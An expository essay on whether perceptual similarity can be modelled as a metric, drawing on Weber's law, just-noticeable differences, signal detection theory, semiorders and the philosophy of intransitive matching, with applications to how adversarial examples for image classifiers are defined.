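# Can human perceptual similarity be modelled by a metric? Just-noticeable differences, perceptual topology and adversarial robustness

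## The question and the ideas it needs

Perceptual similarity is the degree to which two stimuli, such as colours, tones or photographs, seem alike to an observer. Psychologists, colour scientists and engineers commonly model it as a distance. They treat stimuli as points in a space and place the ones that people find similar close together, which turns a judgment into a number they can compute with. Determining whether perception has the properties that mathematicians require of a distance takes both experiments and elementary mathematics.

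George Kamberov's *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (2025) gives a largely negative answer. Kamberov writes that the available observations and models "provide no evidence that biologically plausible perceptual topologies are metric". A topology describes which stimuli lie near which without assigning numbers to the nearness, and it is metric if some distance would produce the same description. In the next sentence, Kamberov makes the stronger claim that perceptual topologies are "rarely metric". That claim needs supporting cases, because a lack of evidence for a metric would only leave the question open. His main case comes from research on just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes that people reliably detect. He considers this one of the few areas where experiments support an account of the perceptual topology.

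The claim matters for machine learning because researchers usually define robustness in terms of distance. Image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures, make errors on slightly altered pictures that would not mislead a person. Researchers call these pictures adversarial examples and usually define them as inputs that the classifier gets wrong but that lie close to inputs it gets right. If the distance does not match human perception, the definition can include alterations that people notice at once and miss pairs of pictures that people cannot tell apart. Kamberov shows a pair of each kind, both labelled by the image classifier MobileNetV2. In the first, a computed perturbation changed a photograph's label from Labrador to Weimaraner, although people can readily see the alteration. In the second, two pictures that most people cannot tell apart received the labels Persian and tabby.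 Kamberov calls inputs of this second kind adversarial Doppelgängers.

### Just-noticeable differences and Weber's law

Two stimuli are indiscriminable when an observer cannot tell them apart in a given context and by a given criterion. Kamberov, following the philosopher Timothy Williamson, calls two inputs indiscriminable to a person at a time if the person cannot then activate the relevant kind of knowledge that they are distinct. In psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli, the criterion is a measured detection rate. The just-noticeable difference (JND) is the stimulus change that an observer detects at a chosen rate, such as 75% correct. According to *A review of human sensory dynamics* (2016), the common methods of measuring thresholds correspond to detection rates between about 65% and 80%.

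In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber found that the just-noticeable difference (JND) for lifted weights is proportional to the starting weight. Weber's law generalises this to other stimuli, with the JND being a constant fraction k of the starting intensity I, or JND = k · I.

Suppose k = 0.1. At an intensity of 100 the JND is 10, so the observer begins to notice an increase at 110. Thus 100 and 109 are indiscriminable, but 100 and 111 are not. At an intensity of 1,000 the JND is 100, so 1,000 and 1,090 are indiscriminable although they are 90 units apart. The ratio w = 1 + k = 1.1 stays fixed, and two intensities are indiscriminable when the larger is less than 1.1 times the smaller.

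The value 0.1 is a round number for illustration, but it is realistic. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) lists typical fractions of about 1/40 for lifted weights, 1/16 for light intensity, 1/4 for odour and 1/3 for taste. The sharp cut at 110 is less realistic, since observers sometimes notice a change of 9 and sometimes miss one of 11. Kamberov's example from Weber's law makes the same simplification.

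Weber's law is an approximation. *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* (Penconek, 2025) reviews the evidence and concludes that the law broadly holds for vision, hearing, pressure, smell and taste, within a reasonable range of intensities. In dim light the fraction k rises. For pure tones it falls slowly as the tone gets louder, a pattern that psychophysicists call the "near miss" to Weber's law. Penconek quotes a formula that Jesteadt, Wier and Green fitted to such tones in 1977, with a criterion of 71% correct: k = 0.463 · (I/I₀)^−0.072, where I₀ is the intensity at the threshold of hearing. This gives k ≈ 0.39 at ten times the threshold intensity and k ≈ 0.12 at a hundred million times. The departure from a constant is real but mild for that range, since k drops to about a third of its value while the intensity grows by seven orders of magnitude.

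Departures from Weber's law are larger for visual displays. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) showed online participants pairs of simple marks that differed in one property, such as length, tilt, luminance or saturation, and asked whether the two were the same or different. How finely people discriminated varied greatly between properties and along the scale of a single property, so the researchers fitted a modified form of Weber's law. They did not calibrate the participants' screens, so their results for colour are less secure than those for length or tilt. An argument that uses one constant k for a whole perceptual space therefore assumes an idealised observer, and its conclusions may depend on that assumption.

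### Metrics, topologies and manifolds

A metric assigns to every pair of points x and y a non-negative number dist(x, y) that satisfies three axioms. The distance is zero only when x and y are the same point. It is symmetric, so dist(x, y) = dist(y, x). It also satisfies the triangle inequality, dist(x, z) ≤ dist(x, y) + dist(y, z), which means that going from x to z through y is never shorter than going directly. The difference |x − y| between two numbers is a metric, but the squared difference (x − y)² violates the triangle inequality, since the distance from 0 to 2 would be 4 directly and only 1 + 1 = 2 through 1.

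A pseudometric is a metric except that distinct points may be at distance zero. One example is the difference in average brightness between two photographs. A picture of a cat and a picture of a street can have the same average brightness, which puts them at distance zero, but symmetry and the triangle inequality still hold. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) uses pseudometrics and the topologies they generate to state a necessary and sufficient condition for a strong form of robustness to adversarial examples.

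A topology describes nearness without assigning distances. It is a collection of subsets of a space, called open sets, that includes the empty set, the whole space, every union of open sets and every intersection of finitely many open sets. A metric generates a topology through its balls, where the ball of radius r > 0 around x is the set of all points whose distance from x is less than r. A set is open if every point in it has some ball around it that lies inside the set. On the number line, the interval from 3 to 5 without its endpoints is open, because a small enough ball around any of its points stays between 3 and 5. If the endpoint 5 is added, the interval is no longer open, because every ball around 5 contains numbers greater than 5.

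Many metrics can generate the same topology. Changing from metres to centimetres multiplies every distance by 100 but leaves the open sets unchanged. For positive intensities, |x − y| and |log x − log y| also generate the same open sets, even though only the logarithmic metric makes the step from 100 to 110 as long as the step from 1,000 to 1,100. A topology is a much coarser description than a metric, so a result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

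A topology is metrizable if some metric generates it. Some topologies are not metrizable, such as the one on two points, a and b, whose open sets are the empty set, {b} and {a, b}. If a metric generated this topology, a and b would be some positive distance r apart, and the ball of radius r/2 around a would contain only a. Then {a} would be open, but it is not. No pseudometric generates this topology either. A pseudometric also allows r to be zero, but then every ball around b would contain a, and {b} would not be open.

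A manifold is a space that looks, near each of its points, like a piece of ordinary flat space of some fixed dimension. The Earth's surface is a manifold, which is why a flat street map works for a town but not for the globe. On a smooth manifold, mathematicians often measure distance along the shortest path that stays within the space, as airlines do with routes over the Earth's surface. Being a manifold is a stronger condition than being metrizable. A figure eight drawn on paper is metrizable, because it inherits ordinary distances from the paper, but it isn't a manifold, because four arms meet at its crossing and no piece of a line looks like that. Kamberov also says that perceptual topologies rarely align with manifold topologies. This could be true even of metrizable spaces, so it is separate from his claim about metrics.

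### Adversarial examples and ℓp norms

*PPD* (2018), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, gives the standard definition of an adversarial image. An altered image x′ is adversarial to a clean image x if dist(x, x′) ≤ ε for some small positive ε and the classifier's label for x′ differs from the true label of x. The distance usually comes from an ℓp norm, which combines the changes δ₁, …, δₙ in the pixel values into a single number, (|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p). For p = 2 this is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change.

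The choice of p can reverse which of two changes to an image counts as smaller. In a grey image of 100 pixels with values between 0 and 1, changing every pixel by 0.03 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.03 and an ℓ2 distance of √(100 × 0.03²) = 0.3. Changing only one pixel, by 0.2, gives a distance of 0.2 by both norms. The first change is therefore smaller by ℓ∞ but larger by ℓ2. These distances alone don't show which change a person would find easier to see.

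Researchers have long acknowledged this gap. *PPD* concedes that the distance should ideally represent visual distance and that no clear mathematical metric for visual distance exists; it says it uses ℓ2 and ℓ∞ so that methods can be compared on common ground. That is a sensible reason for a benchmark, but it doesn't show that the benchmark tracks what people see. Defences are still tested in this form. *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) describes the typical evaluation as measuring a defence's worst-case performance within a specified perturbation budget, which has to be stated in units of some measure. The paper's own criticism is a separate one, that evaluations often isolate one type of perturbation while a real attacker can combine several.

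### Five questions

"Perceptual similarity is not a metric" can mean at least five different things, each a "no" answer to one of the following questions.

1. Is being indiscriminable the same as being at distance zero? Anyone who treats an imperceptible change as no change at all assumes that it is.

2. Is being indiscriminable the same as being within a threshold distance? A perturbation budget that is meant to contain exactly the invisible alterations depends on a "yes", and it further depends on having picked the right distance.

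3. Is the topology that phenomenal neighbourhoods generate metrizable? The phenomenal neighbourhood d(x) is the set of all stimuli indiscriminable from x. In the example with k = 0.1, the neighbourhood of 100 runs from just above 90.9 to just below 110. The perceptual topology is the one that results from taking all these neighbourhoods as open sets, and it is what Kamberov has in mind when he writes "rarely metric".

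4. Do judged dissimilarities obey the metric axioms? Here the evidence consists of people's judgments of how different two stimuli seem, and the stimuli may be as far apart as a lemon and a lorry. Nobody needs an experiment to learn whether observers can tell those two apart, but how their judgments fit together is an empirical matter.

5. Do small distances add up to large ones? Gustav Fechner, who built on Weber's work, held that sensation grows with the logarithm of intensity, and one way to reach this is to count every JND as an equal step. With w = 1.1, an intensity of 200 lies about 7.3 such steps above 100, since log 2 / log 1.1 ≈ 7.3. It remains to find out whether observers judge the whole difference to be about seven times as large as one step.

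Examples unrelated to perception are enough to show that a "no" to one of these questions does not generally imply a "no" to the others. Suppose a tailor counts two customers as the same height if they differ by less than 2 cm. Customers of 170 cm and 171 cm then count as the same height even though the distance between them is not zero, so the answer to question 1 is "no". The answer to question 2 is "yes", because a tape measure and a 2 cm cut-off describe the tailor's practice exactly.

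Question 3 is also separate from the others. A metric generates its open sets from balls of every radius, including arbitrarily small ones, whereas the observer's threshold fixes the size of phenomenal neighbourhoods. Unions and finite intersections of these neighbourhoods may or may not produce the missing small sets. A metric with a cut-off can therefore describe exactly which stimuli are indiscriminable even when the topology that the neighbourhoods generate is not metrizable.

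A metric can fail to describe people's ratings and still describe their thresholds. If people's dissimilarity judgments behaved like the squared difference (x − y)², they would break the triangle inequality, and the answer to question 4 would be no. But (x − y)² is below 100 exactly when |x − y| is below 10, so an ordinary metric with a cut-off would still pick out the same pairs. The answer to question 5 alone can also be no. Under the distance √|x − y|, which obeys all three axioms, 0 to 1 and 1 to 2 are both 1, while 0 to 2 is only about 1.41. The two short distances add up to more than the long one, which the triangle inequality allows.

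A "no" to question 2 implies a "no" to question 1, and this is the only dependence among the five questions. If the indiscriminable pairs were exactly the pairs at distance zero, a distance that takes only the values 0 and 1 would also separate them from all other pairs, with any cut-off between 0 and 1. The tailor's case shows that the reverse implication does not hold.

Kamberov's paper gives a reason to keep the questions apart. He claims that perceptual topologies are rarely metric, but he also defines a metric on stimuli, based on the number of indiscriminable steps that lead from one to another, and states that this metric does not generate the perceptual topology. His claim therefore answers question 3 and is compatible with there being a perceptual distance that is useful for other purposes.

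## What a just-noticeable difference measures

The first three questions all depend on which pairs of stimuli count as indiscriminable, and this depends on how an experimenter measures a threshold.

### From answers to a threshold

In a two-alternative forced-choice task, the observer gets two stimuli and must say which one contains a signal or has more of some property, guessing if necessary. In *Contrast detection and near threshold discrimination in human vision*, for example, each trial had two 100-millisecond intervals, 600 milliseconds apart. One interval contained a striped pattern, and the other contained either a fainter pattern or nothing. The observer pressed a key to say which interval had the stronger pattern.

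The experimenter repeats such trials with differences of various sizes and plots the percentage of correct answers against the size of the difference. This curve is the psychometric function. With two alternatives, it starts at 50%, where the observer is guessing, and rises smoothly towards 100%. The threshold is the difference at which the curve crosses a percentage the experimenter has chosen. A 75% threshold is halfway between guessing and perfect performance, but the curve has no special feature there. Solomon (2007), in *Contrast discrimination*, gave observers four alternatives, so that guessing would yield 25%, and put the threshold at 62%.

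In other tasks, the observer answers "yes" or "no" to a single stimulus, or "same" or "different" to a pair. The observer also has to decide how much evidence is enough to say "yes" or "different", and two people who see equally well may decide differently.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory explains why the curve is smooth. It assumes that each presentation of a stimulus produces a single internal value, which varies even when the stimulus stays the same. Some of the variation comes from outside the observer, such as the random number of photons that reach the eye from a dim light, and some comes from the nervous system. In the standard version, the values for each of the two stimuli being compared follow a normal distribution, and the two distributions have the same standard deviation. The measure d′ ("d prime") is the distance between their means divided by that standard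 deviation.

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of an observer who says "yes" on 47 of 60 trials with a signal (78%) and on 21 of 60 trials without one (35%). These rates correspond to 0.78 and −0.39 standard deviations on the normal curve, and d′ is the difference, 1.17. If the observer lowered the cut-off for saying "yes" by half a standard deviation, correct detections would rise to 90% and false alarms to 55%, but d′ would still be 1.17. d′ therefore measures sensitivity separately from willingness to say "yes", while the percentage of "yes" answers mixes the two.

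In a two-alternative task, the best strategy is to pick the stimulus that produced the larger internal value. This value has a mean of 0 for the weaker stimulus and d′ for the stronger one, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The difference between the two values (stronger minus weaker) has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of independent noises add. The observer is correct when this difference is positive, which has probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Since Φ(0.674) = 0.75, an accuracy of 75% corresponds to d′ = 0.674 × √2 ≈ 0.95. Landy mentions d′ = 1 as a possible criterion for a JND, which corresponds to an accuracy of 76%.

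The same internal noise produces a very different score when the observer has to say "same" or "different". Suppose the observer answers "different" whenever the two internal values are further apart than some cut-off, and half of the pairs are identical. For d′ = 0.95, the best cut-off is about 1.47 standard deviations of the noise. The observer then answers correctly on 70% of identical pairs and 40% of different ones, or 55% overall. The table below applies both rules to the observer with k = 0.1 and a starting intensity of 100, assuming that d′ grows in proportion to the increase and that the observer always uses the best cut-off.

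| Increase from 100 | d′ | Correct on "which is stronger?" | Correct on "same or different?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 53% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.48 | 63% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 75% | 55% |
| 20 | 1.91 | 91% | 67% |
| 27 | 2.58 | 97% | 75% |

With the criterion fixed at 75% correct, the JND is 10 in one task and about 27 in the other, although the observer's senses are the same in both. On the first task, increases of 9 and 11 would give 73% and 77% correct, and even an increase of 1 would raise the expected score to 53%. A short experiment would probably miss that effect, because it would take about 1,400 trials for 53% to be two standard errors above chance.

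Landy notes that many combinations of encoding and noise are consistent with Weber's law. If the mean internal value equals the intensity, the noise must grow in proportion to intensity, with a standard deviation of about 10.5% of the intensity in the example. If the internal value grows with the logarithm of intensity, the noise can be constant. Thresholds alone therefore don't determine how sensation grows with intensity, which matters for Fechner's addition of JNDs.

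### The dispute over a sensory threshold

Fechner treated the threshold as a real boundary, below which a stimulus or a difference has no conscious effect. In the 1880s, Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow tested how well people could discriminate weights and concluded that no such boundary existed. Swets (1961) put the issue into the title of an article in *Science*, *Is There a Sensory Threshold?*

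High-threshold theory, the strictest version of the classical view, holds that a signal either crosses the threshold or leaves no usable trace, and that noise alone never crosses it, so all false alarms are guesses. In Landy's example, an observer who guesses "yes" on 35% of undetected trials must detect two thirds of the signals to reach 78% correct detections. If the guessing rate rises to 55%, the theory predicts about 85% correct detections, whereas signal detection theory predicts 90%. When correct detections are plotted against false alarms across all guessing rates, high-threshold theory predicts a straight line and signal detection theory predicts a bowed curve. Measured points follow a bowed curve, which a National Academies volume gives as one reason for rejecting the high-threshold model.

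The model also gives unstable thresholds. With its correction for guessing, the observer with the 90% and 55% above would seem to detect 78% of the signals instead of two thirds, even though sensitivity has not changed. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* found the same tendency in mice, whose estimated thresholds after the correction were lower where false alarms were more common, with a correlation of −0.88.

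In a second test, observers who choose wrongly choose again. If a signal below the threshold gives the observer no information, the second choice should be a guess. In *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory* (Perez, Donoso and Medina, 2010), five people tried to pick which of three intervals contained a weak vibration on the fingertip. Of 223 second choices, 150 (67%) were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With weaker vibrations and six people, 536 of 932 (about 58%) were correct.

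Experiments on vision have given less uniform results. In 1961, Wilson Tanner, Theodore Birdsall and Swets found that observers' second choices were better than chance. Solomon repeated their test with faint striped patterns. Two of his three observers also made second choices that were better than chance, but the results of the third, Solomon himself, fitted a high threshold. He suggests that he may have made his second choices more or less at random, but says he has no definitive answer. He also cites an earlier attempt in which only one of three observers did better than chance.

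On balance, this evidence counts against a high threshold where the usual methods place it, but it doesn't rule out a much lower one. Perez and colleagues accept that extremely weak vibrations may have no effect at all, and a model with a low threshold can also account for successful second choices. But the JND for an observer with a low threshold would still be a point the experimenter picked on a smooth curve, somewhere above that threshold.

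This affects what "indiscriminable" can mean. A high threshold would naturally divide the pairs an observer can tell apart from those they cannot. Without one, an experimenter can either require performance exactly at chance, which no finite number of trials can establish, or choose a rate such as 75% and accept that observers still get some information about pairs that fall below it. The choice also affects whether indiscriminability is transitive.

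### Dependence on conditions

Even with a fixed task and criterion, thresholds change with viewing conditions. For flashes shorter than about a tenth of a second, the eye roughly adds up light over time, so halving the duration doubles the intensity needed for detection. Adaptation has a larger effect. After half an hour in the dark, people can detect lights thousands of times dimmer than they could when they first came in from sunlight.

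The just-noticeable difference also depends on the contrast already present. Solomon's observers could detect a striped pattern on a blank screen at about 6% to 7% of the maximum contrast. When all the patterns already had some contrast and the observer had to find the one with more, the threshold first fell and then rose as the shared contrast grew. The initial fall is inconsistent with Weber's law. One observer's threshold was similar to two others' on the blank screen but lower at high contrast, so rescaling one person's thresholds by a constant would not reproduce another's.

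Lapses of attention raise a measured threshold even when perception is otherwise unchanged. If the observer in the table guesses on a fifth of trials, they must be correct on about 81% of the rest to score 75% overall, which requires an increase of 13 instead of 10. Expectation also changes yes–no thresholds. Perez and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reported a vibration half of the time at an amplitude of either 1.3 or 2.3 micrometres, depending only on how many of the trials contained a vibration.

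"The indiscriminability relation" is therefore shorthand for a family of relations, one for each combination of observer, task, criterion and viewing conditions. Kamberov's definition allows for this because it refers to a person at a time and in a context. A claim that two images are indiscriminable must include the same details to be testable.

Studies of image perturbations differ on these details. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses a pilot discrimination test to set its smallest perturbations below the threshold for noticing noise. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which people judge whether each of 50 images has been perturbed, with changes of up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels on the usual 255-level scale. A person could fail to identify an image as altered when seeing it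 on its own and still pick it out easily beside the original.

### Perturbations that people hardly notice

A change can also influence people's choices even when they cannot report it. The first evidence on adversarial images used changes that people could see. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues changed pixel values by up to ε = 32 levels to make ten neural networks mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and asked them to choose between the two classes.

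Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the perturbed pictures than on clean ones. A control used the same perturbations turned upside down, which keeps their size but misaligns them with the picture. Only 22 of the 35 were less accurate with the original perturbation than with this control, but the average difference was significant. In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, a participant might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". People chose the targeted class significantly more than half of the time. Without a time limit, the perturbations generally did not change what people took the pictures to show.

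Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, with ε between 2 and 16. They showed participants online two altered versions of one picture, which stayed on the screen until the participant had answered a question such as "which image looks more cat-like?". Three experiments, each with almost 400 people, used different comparisons:

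- In one, networks had made a picture of a cat more cat-like in one version and less so in the other. Simple sharpening or blurring could explain a preference here.
- In another, one version of a picture of something else carried a perturbation towards "cat", and the other carried the same perturbation flipped from left to right.
- In the last, the two versions carried perturbations towards different wrong classes, such as "cat" and "truck", and participants answered the question for each class in alternating blocks. A general preference for the less distorted picture could not produce the right answer to both questions.

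In all three experiments, people tended to choose the same version as the networks. The 95% confidence interval for the average shift from 50% was 3 to 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two, and the shift grew with ε. At ε = 2 in the last experiment, participants chose in line with the perturbation on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a neural network that was not used to compute the perturbations.

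The 52% corresponds to d′ ≈ 0.07, about a thirteenth of the value at a 75% threshold. The researchers could measure such a small effect because they had so many answers. Each of the 389 people completed 96 scored trials, divided evenly among four values of ε, which gives about 9,300 answers at ε = 2. The standard error is then about half a percentage point, and the 2-point shift is almost four times that. This rough calculation agrees with the reported test, in which the shift was 3.45 standard errors.

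*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), written by two of the researchers, reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. The difference between the versions was largely *not reported*, but it was not *without effect*. Whether it was *not discriminated* depends on the criterion. A rate of 52% is far below 75%, so the pair is indiscriminable by that threshold, but it is discriminable if the criterion is performing reliably above chance. The figure also applies only to questions about which version looked more like a given class, such as a cat or a truck. The main experiments did not ask participants whether the two versions were the same, and someone looking for any difference might have done better.

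No other group appears to have repeated these experiments directly, and related work gives mixed support. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) confirms that perturbations computed from ordinary networks have a very weak effect on the categories people report. Perturbations from networks trained to resist attack, however, changed about 90% of people's answers at an ℓ2 budget of 30. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that images from common attacks mislead people, in contrast to the earlier results without a time limit.

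*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) challenges the claim in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) that people can anticipate how machines will label such images. Agreement between people and machines fell to near chance when the experiments controlled the choice of images and answer options. Many of the images were obviously artificial, so the result doesn't directly undermine the 2023 experiments. But it shows that a forced choice can produce agreement from superficial cues such as colour, so the last of the three comparisons is the most convincing.

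A pair at ε = 2 could still count as indiscriminable under Kamberov's criterion, which is whether a person can activate knowledge that the two inputs are distinct. People who feel that they are guessing arguably cannot. The small shift in choices also does not mean that people see a different object. Veerabadran and colleagues report that participants made relatively few errors when they classified single perturbed pictures, even at ε = 16. It is therefore reasonable to require a classifier to keep its label across such a pair, even though the perturbation measurably affects people.

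## Why indiscriminable steps can add up to a visible difference

Three stimuli are enough to show that being indiscriminable is different from being at distance zero. Suppose an observer cannot tell A from B or B from C but can tell A from C. For the observer with k = 0.1, intensities of 100, 108 and 116 are an example. The ratios between neighbours are 1.08 and about 1.07, both below the 1.1 needed to tell two intensities apart, while 116 is 1.16 times 100.

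Matching stimuli cannot always have the same appearance. If they did, A would look exactly like B and B exactly like C, so A would look exactly like C, but the observer can tell A and C apart. A metric or pseudometric that assigned zero distance to every matching pair would have the same problem. By the triangle inequality, dist(A, C) ≤ dist(A, B) + dist(B, C) = 0 + 0 = 0, so it would also assign zero distance to A and C.

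The argument needs only one such triple, but all three comparisons must use the same observer, criterion and viewing conditions. Otherwise "matches" would change its meaning from one premise to the next. Most writers assume that such triples exist, but the psychologist Ehtibar Dzhafarov and colleagues dispute this, citing matching experiments.

### From Poincaré to Wright

In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), Henri Poincaré described a 10-gram weight that feels the same as an 11-gram weight, which feels the same as a 12-gram weight, although the 10-gram and 12-gram weights feel different. He wrote this as A = B, B = C, A < C and called it the formula of the physical continuum. He thought mathematicians had invented their own continuum, in which the three weights have three different values, to escape the apparent contradiction. A one-gram step is about a tenth of these weights, well above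 the typical Weber fraction of 1/40 for lifted weights, but the same pattern would occur with smaller steps.

Nelson Goodman looked for a kind of sameness that is transitive. In *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), he counts two qualities as the same only if they match exactly the same things. A and B therefore differ, even though they match each other, because C matches B but not A. In terms of perceptual topologies, Goodman requires x and y to have the same phenomenal neighbourhood, d(x) = d(y), which makes sameness transitive because equality of sets is transitive.

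The criterion distinguishes any two intensities, however close. With k = 0.1, for example, the neighbourhood of 100 ends at 110 and that of 100.1 ends at 110.11, so an intensity of 110.05 matches 100.1 but not 100. Michael Dummett objected to this in "Wang's Paradox" (1975). Morrison restates the objection in *Triangulating How Things Look* with a visually impaired observer who cannot discriminate locations less than a millimetre apart. The criterion counts two locations a nanometre apart as different for her, because a third location can be just under a millimetre from one and just over a millimetre from the other. It is hard to see how such a difference could be part of how things look to her.

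Crispin Wright, also in 1975, tried to prove that matching cannot be transitive. He considered a change that looks smooth, such as a spectrum running from red to orange, and assumed for the sake of argument that matching is transitive. He then chose two stages that look different but are close enough that every stage between them matches one or the other. No stage can match both, because the two ends would then match each other. The stages between them therefore fall into two adjoining groups, and every stage in one group looks different from every stage in the other. A jump would be visible where the groups meet, which contradicts the assumption that the change looks smooth.

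De Clercq and Horsten (2004) give a shorter proof in *Perceptual Indiscriminability*. They assume that a physical quantity varies continuously, that the observer can tell at least two of its values apart, and that the observer can never tell apart values closer than some amount d. A finite chain of steps smaller than d then connects the two distinguishable values. Somewhere along the chain is the first stimulus that the observer can tell from the starting point. The stimulus just before it matches both, so the three form an intransitive triple. Kamberov similarly follows a chain to find matching inputs that a classifier labels differently.

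The assumption about d is the most open to doubt. It holds under a 75% criterion, because accuracy always falls below 75% when the difference is small enough. If the criterion is doing better than chance, the assumption contradicts the standard version of signal detection theory, in which even the smallest difference raises expected accuracy slightly above 50%.

### Semiorders

A numerical scale can describe intransitive matching. Luce (1956) addressed the problem for preferences in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. Economists generally assumed that indifference is transitive, which would require people to discriminate perfectly between degrees of liking. Luce's counterexample is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. If 401 cups range from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube, the person is indifferent between neighbouring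 cups but still prefers the first to the last.

Luce called the structure behind such preferences a semiorder. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes simplified his definition in 1958. In their version, the relation "noticeably greater than" is a semiorder if it meets three conditions:

- No stimulus is noticeably greater than itself.
- If x is noticeably greater than y, and z is noticeably greater than v, then x is noticeably greater than v or z is noticeably greater than y.
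- If x is noticeably greater than y, and y is noticeably greater than z, then any further stimulus v is noticeably less than x or noticeably greater than z.

Two stimuli match if neither is noticeably greater than the other. The last condition means that no stimulus matches both ends of two successive noticeable steps. For example, if k = 0.1, the intensities 100, 110 and 121 are spaced one JND apart. Any intensity that matches 100 is below 110, and any that matches 121 is above 110, so none matches both.

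Scott and Suppes also proved that, for every semiorder on a finite set, each stimulus x can be assigned a number u(x) so that x is noticeably greater than y exactly when u(x) exceeds u(y) by at least a fixed amount, such as 1. For the observer with k = 0.1, one such function is u(x) = log(x/100) / log 1.1. It gives the intensities 100, 108 and 116 the values 0, 0.81 and 1.56, so neighbours are less than 1 apart although the first and last are more than 1 apart.

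The stimuli therefore lie on an ordinary line, and the metric |u(x) − u(y)|, together with a cut-off, describes the matches exactly. For this observer, the answer to question 1 is "no" and to question 2 is "yes".

Thresholds also help determine the scale. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* points out that utility functions are almost unique when JNDs are positive. If an observer discriminated perfectly, any scale that kept the stimuli in the right order would describe the results equally well. With k = 0.1, however, 110 must lie exactly one unit above 100, 121 one unit above 110, and so on. The scale can then vary only in how it spaces stimuli within a single step.

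Semiorders apply to stimuli that vary from less to more, whereas colours and photographs vary in several ways at once. Suppose four colours lie at the corners of a square with sides of 0.8, and two colours match if they are less than 1 apart. Each colour matches its two neighbours but not the colour at the opposite corner, which is 1.13 away. The four colours cannot be placed on a line so that the same cut-off gives the same matches. If two opposite colours were at least 1 apart on the line, the other two, which match both of them, would have to be less than 1 from each other and so would match too. Ordinary distance in the plane still describes the pattern.

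### How the criterion creates intransitivity

An observer with no sensory threshold can still produce an intransitive triple. Suppose A, B and C lie in that order on a line, with d′ = 0.6 between neighbours. Because the internal noise is the same for all three, d′ between A and C is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. When the observer has to say which of two stimuli is stronger, accuracy is Φ(d′/√2), which is Φ(0.42) ≈ 66% for neighbours and Φ(0.85) ≈ 80% for A and C. If the cutoff for discriminability lies between these values, at 75% for example, only A and C count as discriminable.

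| Pair | d′ | Accuracy | Match if the criterion is 75% correct? | Match if the criterion is better than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 66% | Yes | No |
| B and C | 0.6 | 66% | Yes | No |
| A and C | 1.2 | 80% | No | No |

The 75% criterion makes matching intransitive, although the underlying scale is metric. If two stimuli instead match only when an observer does no better than chance at telling them apart, none of the three pairs match and the intransitivity disappears. In this model, only stimuli with d′ = 0 match by that criterion, so matching means being at distance zero, and the answer to question 1 changes to "yes".

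The experimenter must decide from a limited number of trials whether an observer is doing better than chance. With 100 trials per pair, a score has to reach 60% to be two standard errors above chance. If d′ between neighbours were 0.3, the expected scores would be 58% for neighbours and 66% for the ends. Because actual scores vary, the experimenter would find an intransitive triple about a third of the time. With 1,000 trials per pair, the experimenter would almost never find one, because the expected score for neighbours would be about five standard errors above chance. Whether a triple appears intransitive therefore depends on the number of trials as well as the observer's perception.

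Noise also makes Goodman's criterion difficult to apply. Morrison argues that, because the visual system varies randomly, people often can't use a third object to discover whether two matching objects really look the same.

The observer in the earlier table needs more trials to distinguish intensities of 100 and 101 through a third stimulus than by comparing them directly. When each is compared with the third, at 110, accuracy is 75% for 100 and 73% for 101. Establishing that difference at two standard errors takes about 3,200 trials per comparison, or 6,400 in total. Comparing 100 with 101 directly takes about 1,400.

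### Whether appearances themselves are intransitive

These results concern what observers can detect, and some philosophers deny that appearances themselves are intransitive. Graff argued in *The Phenomena of Vagueness* (1997) that "looks the same as" may well be transitive, and she developed the argument, as Fara, in *Phenomenal continua and the sorites* (2001). She considers a row of 30 colour patches in which the first looks red, the last looks orange, and each supposedly looks the same as its neighbours. It seems obvious that if two patches look the same and one looks red, the other looks red too. But applying this principle 29 times implies that the last patch looks red. Graff keeps the principle and doubts that such a row is possible.

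Chuard and Corry reply in *Looks Non-transitive!* that the principle and intransitivity are compatible. Three neighbouring patches can all look red even if the first and third look different from each other. To avoid the paradox, Graff needs only one pair of neighbours somewhere in the row to look different, and the rest of the row could still contain intransitive triples. This reply seems right, but it removes a reason to reject intransitive appearances without showing that they exist.

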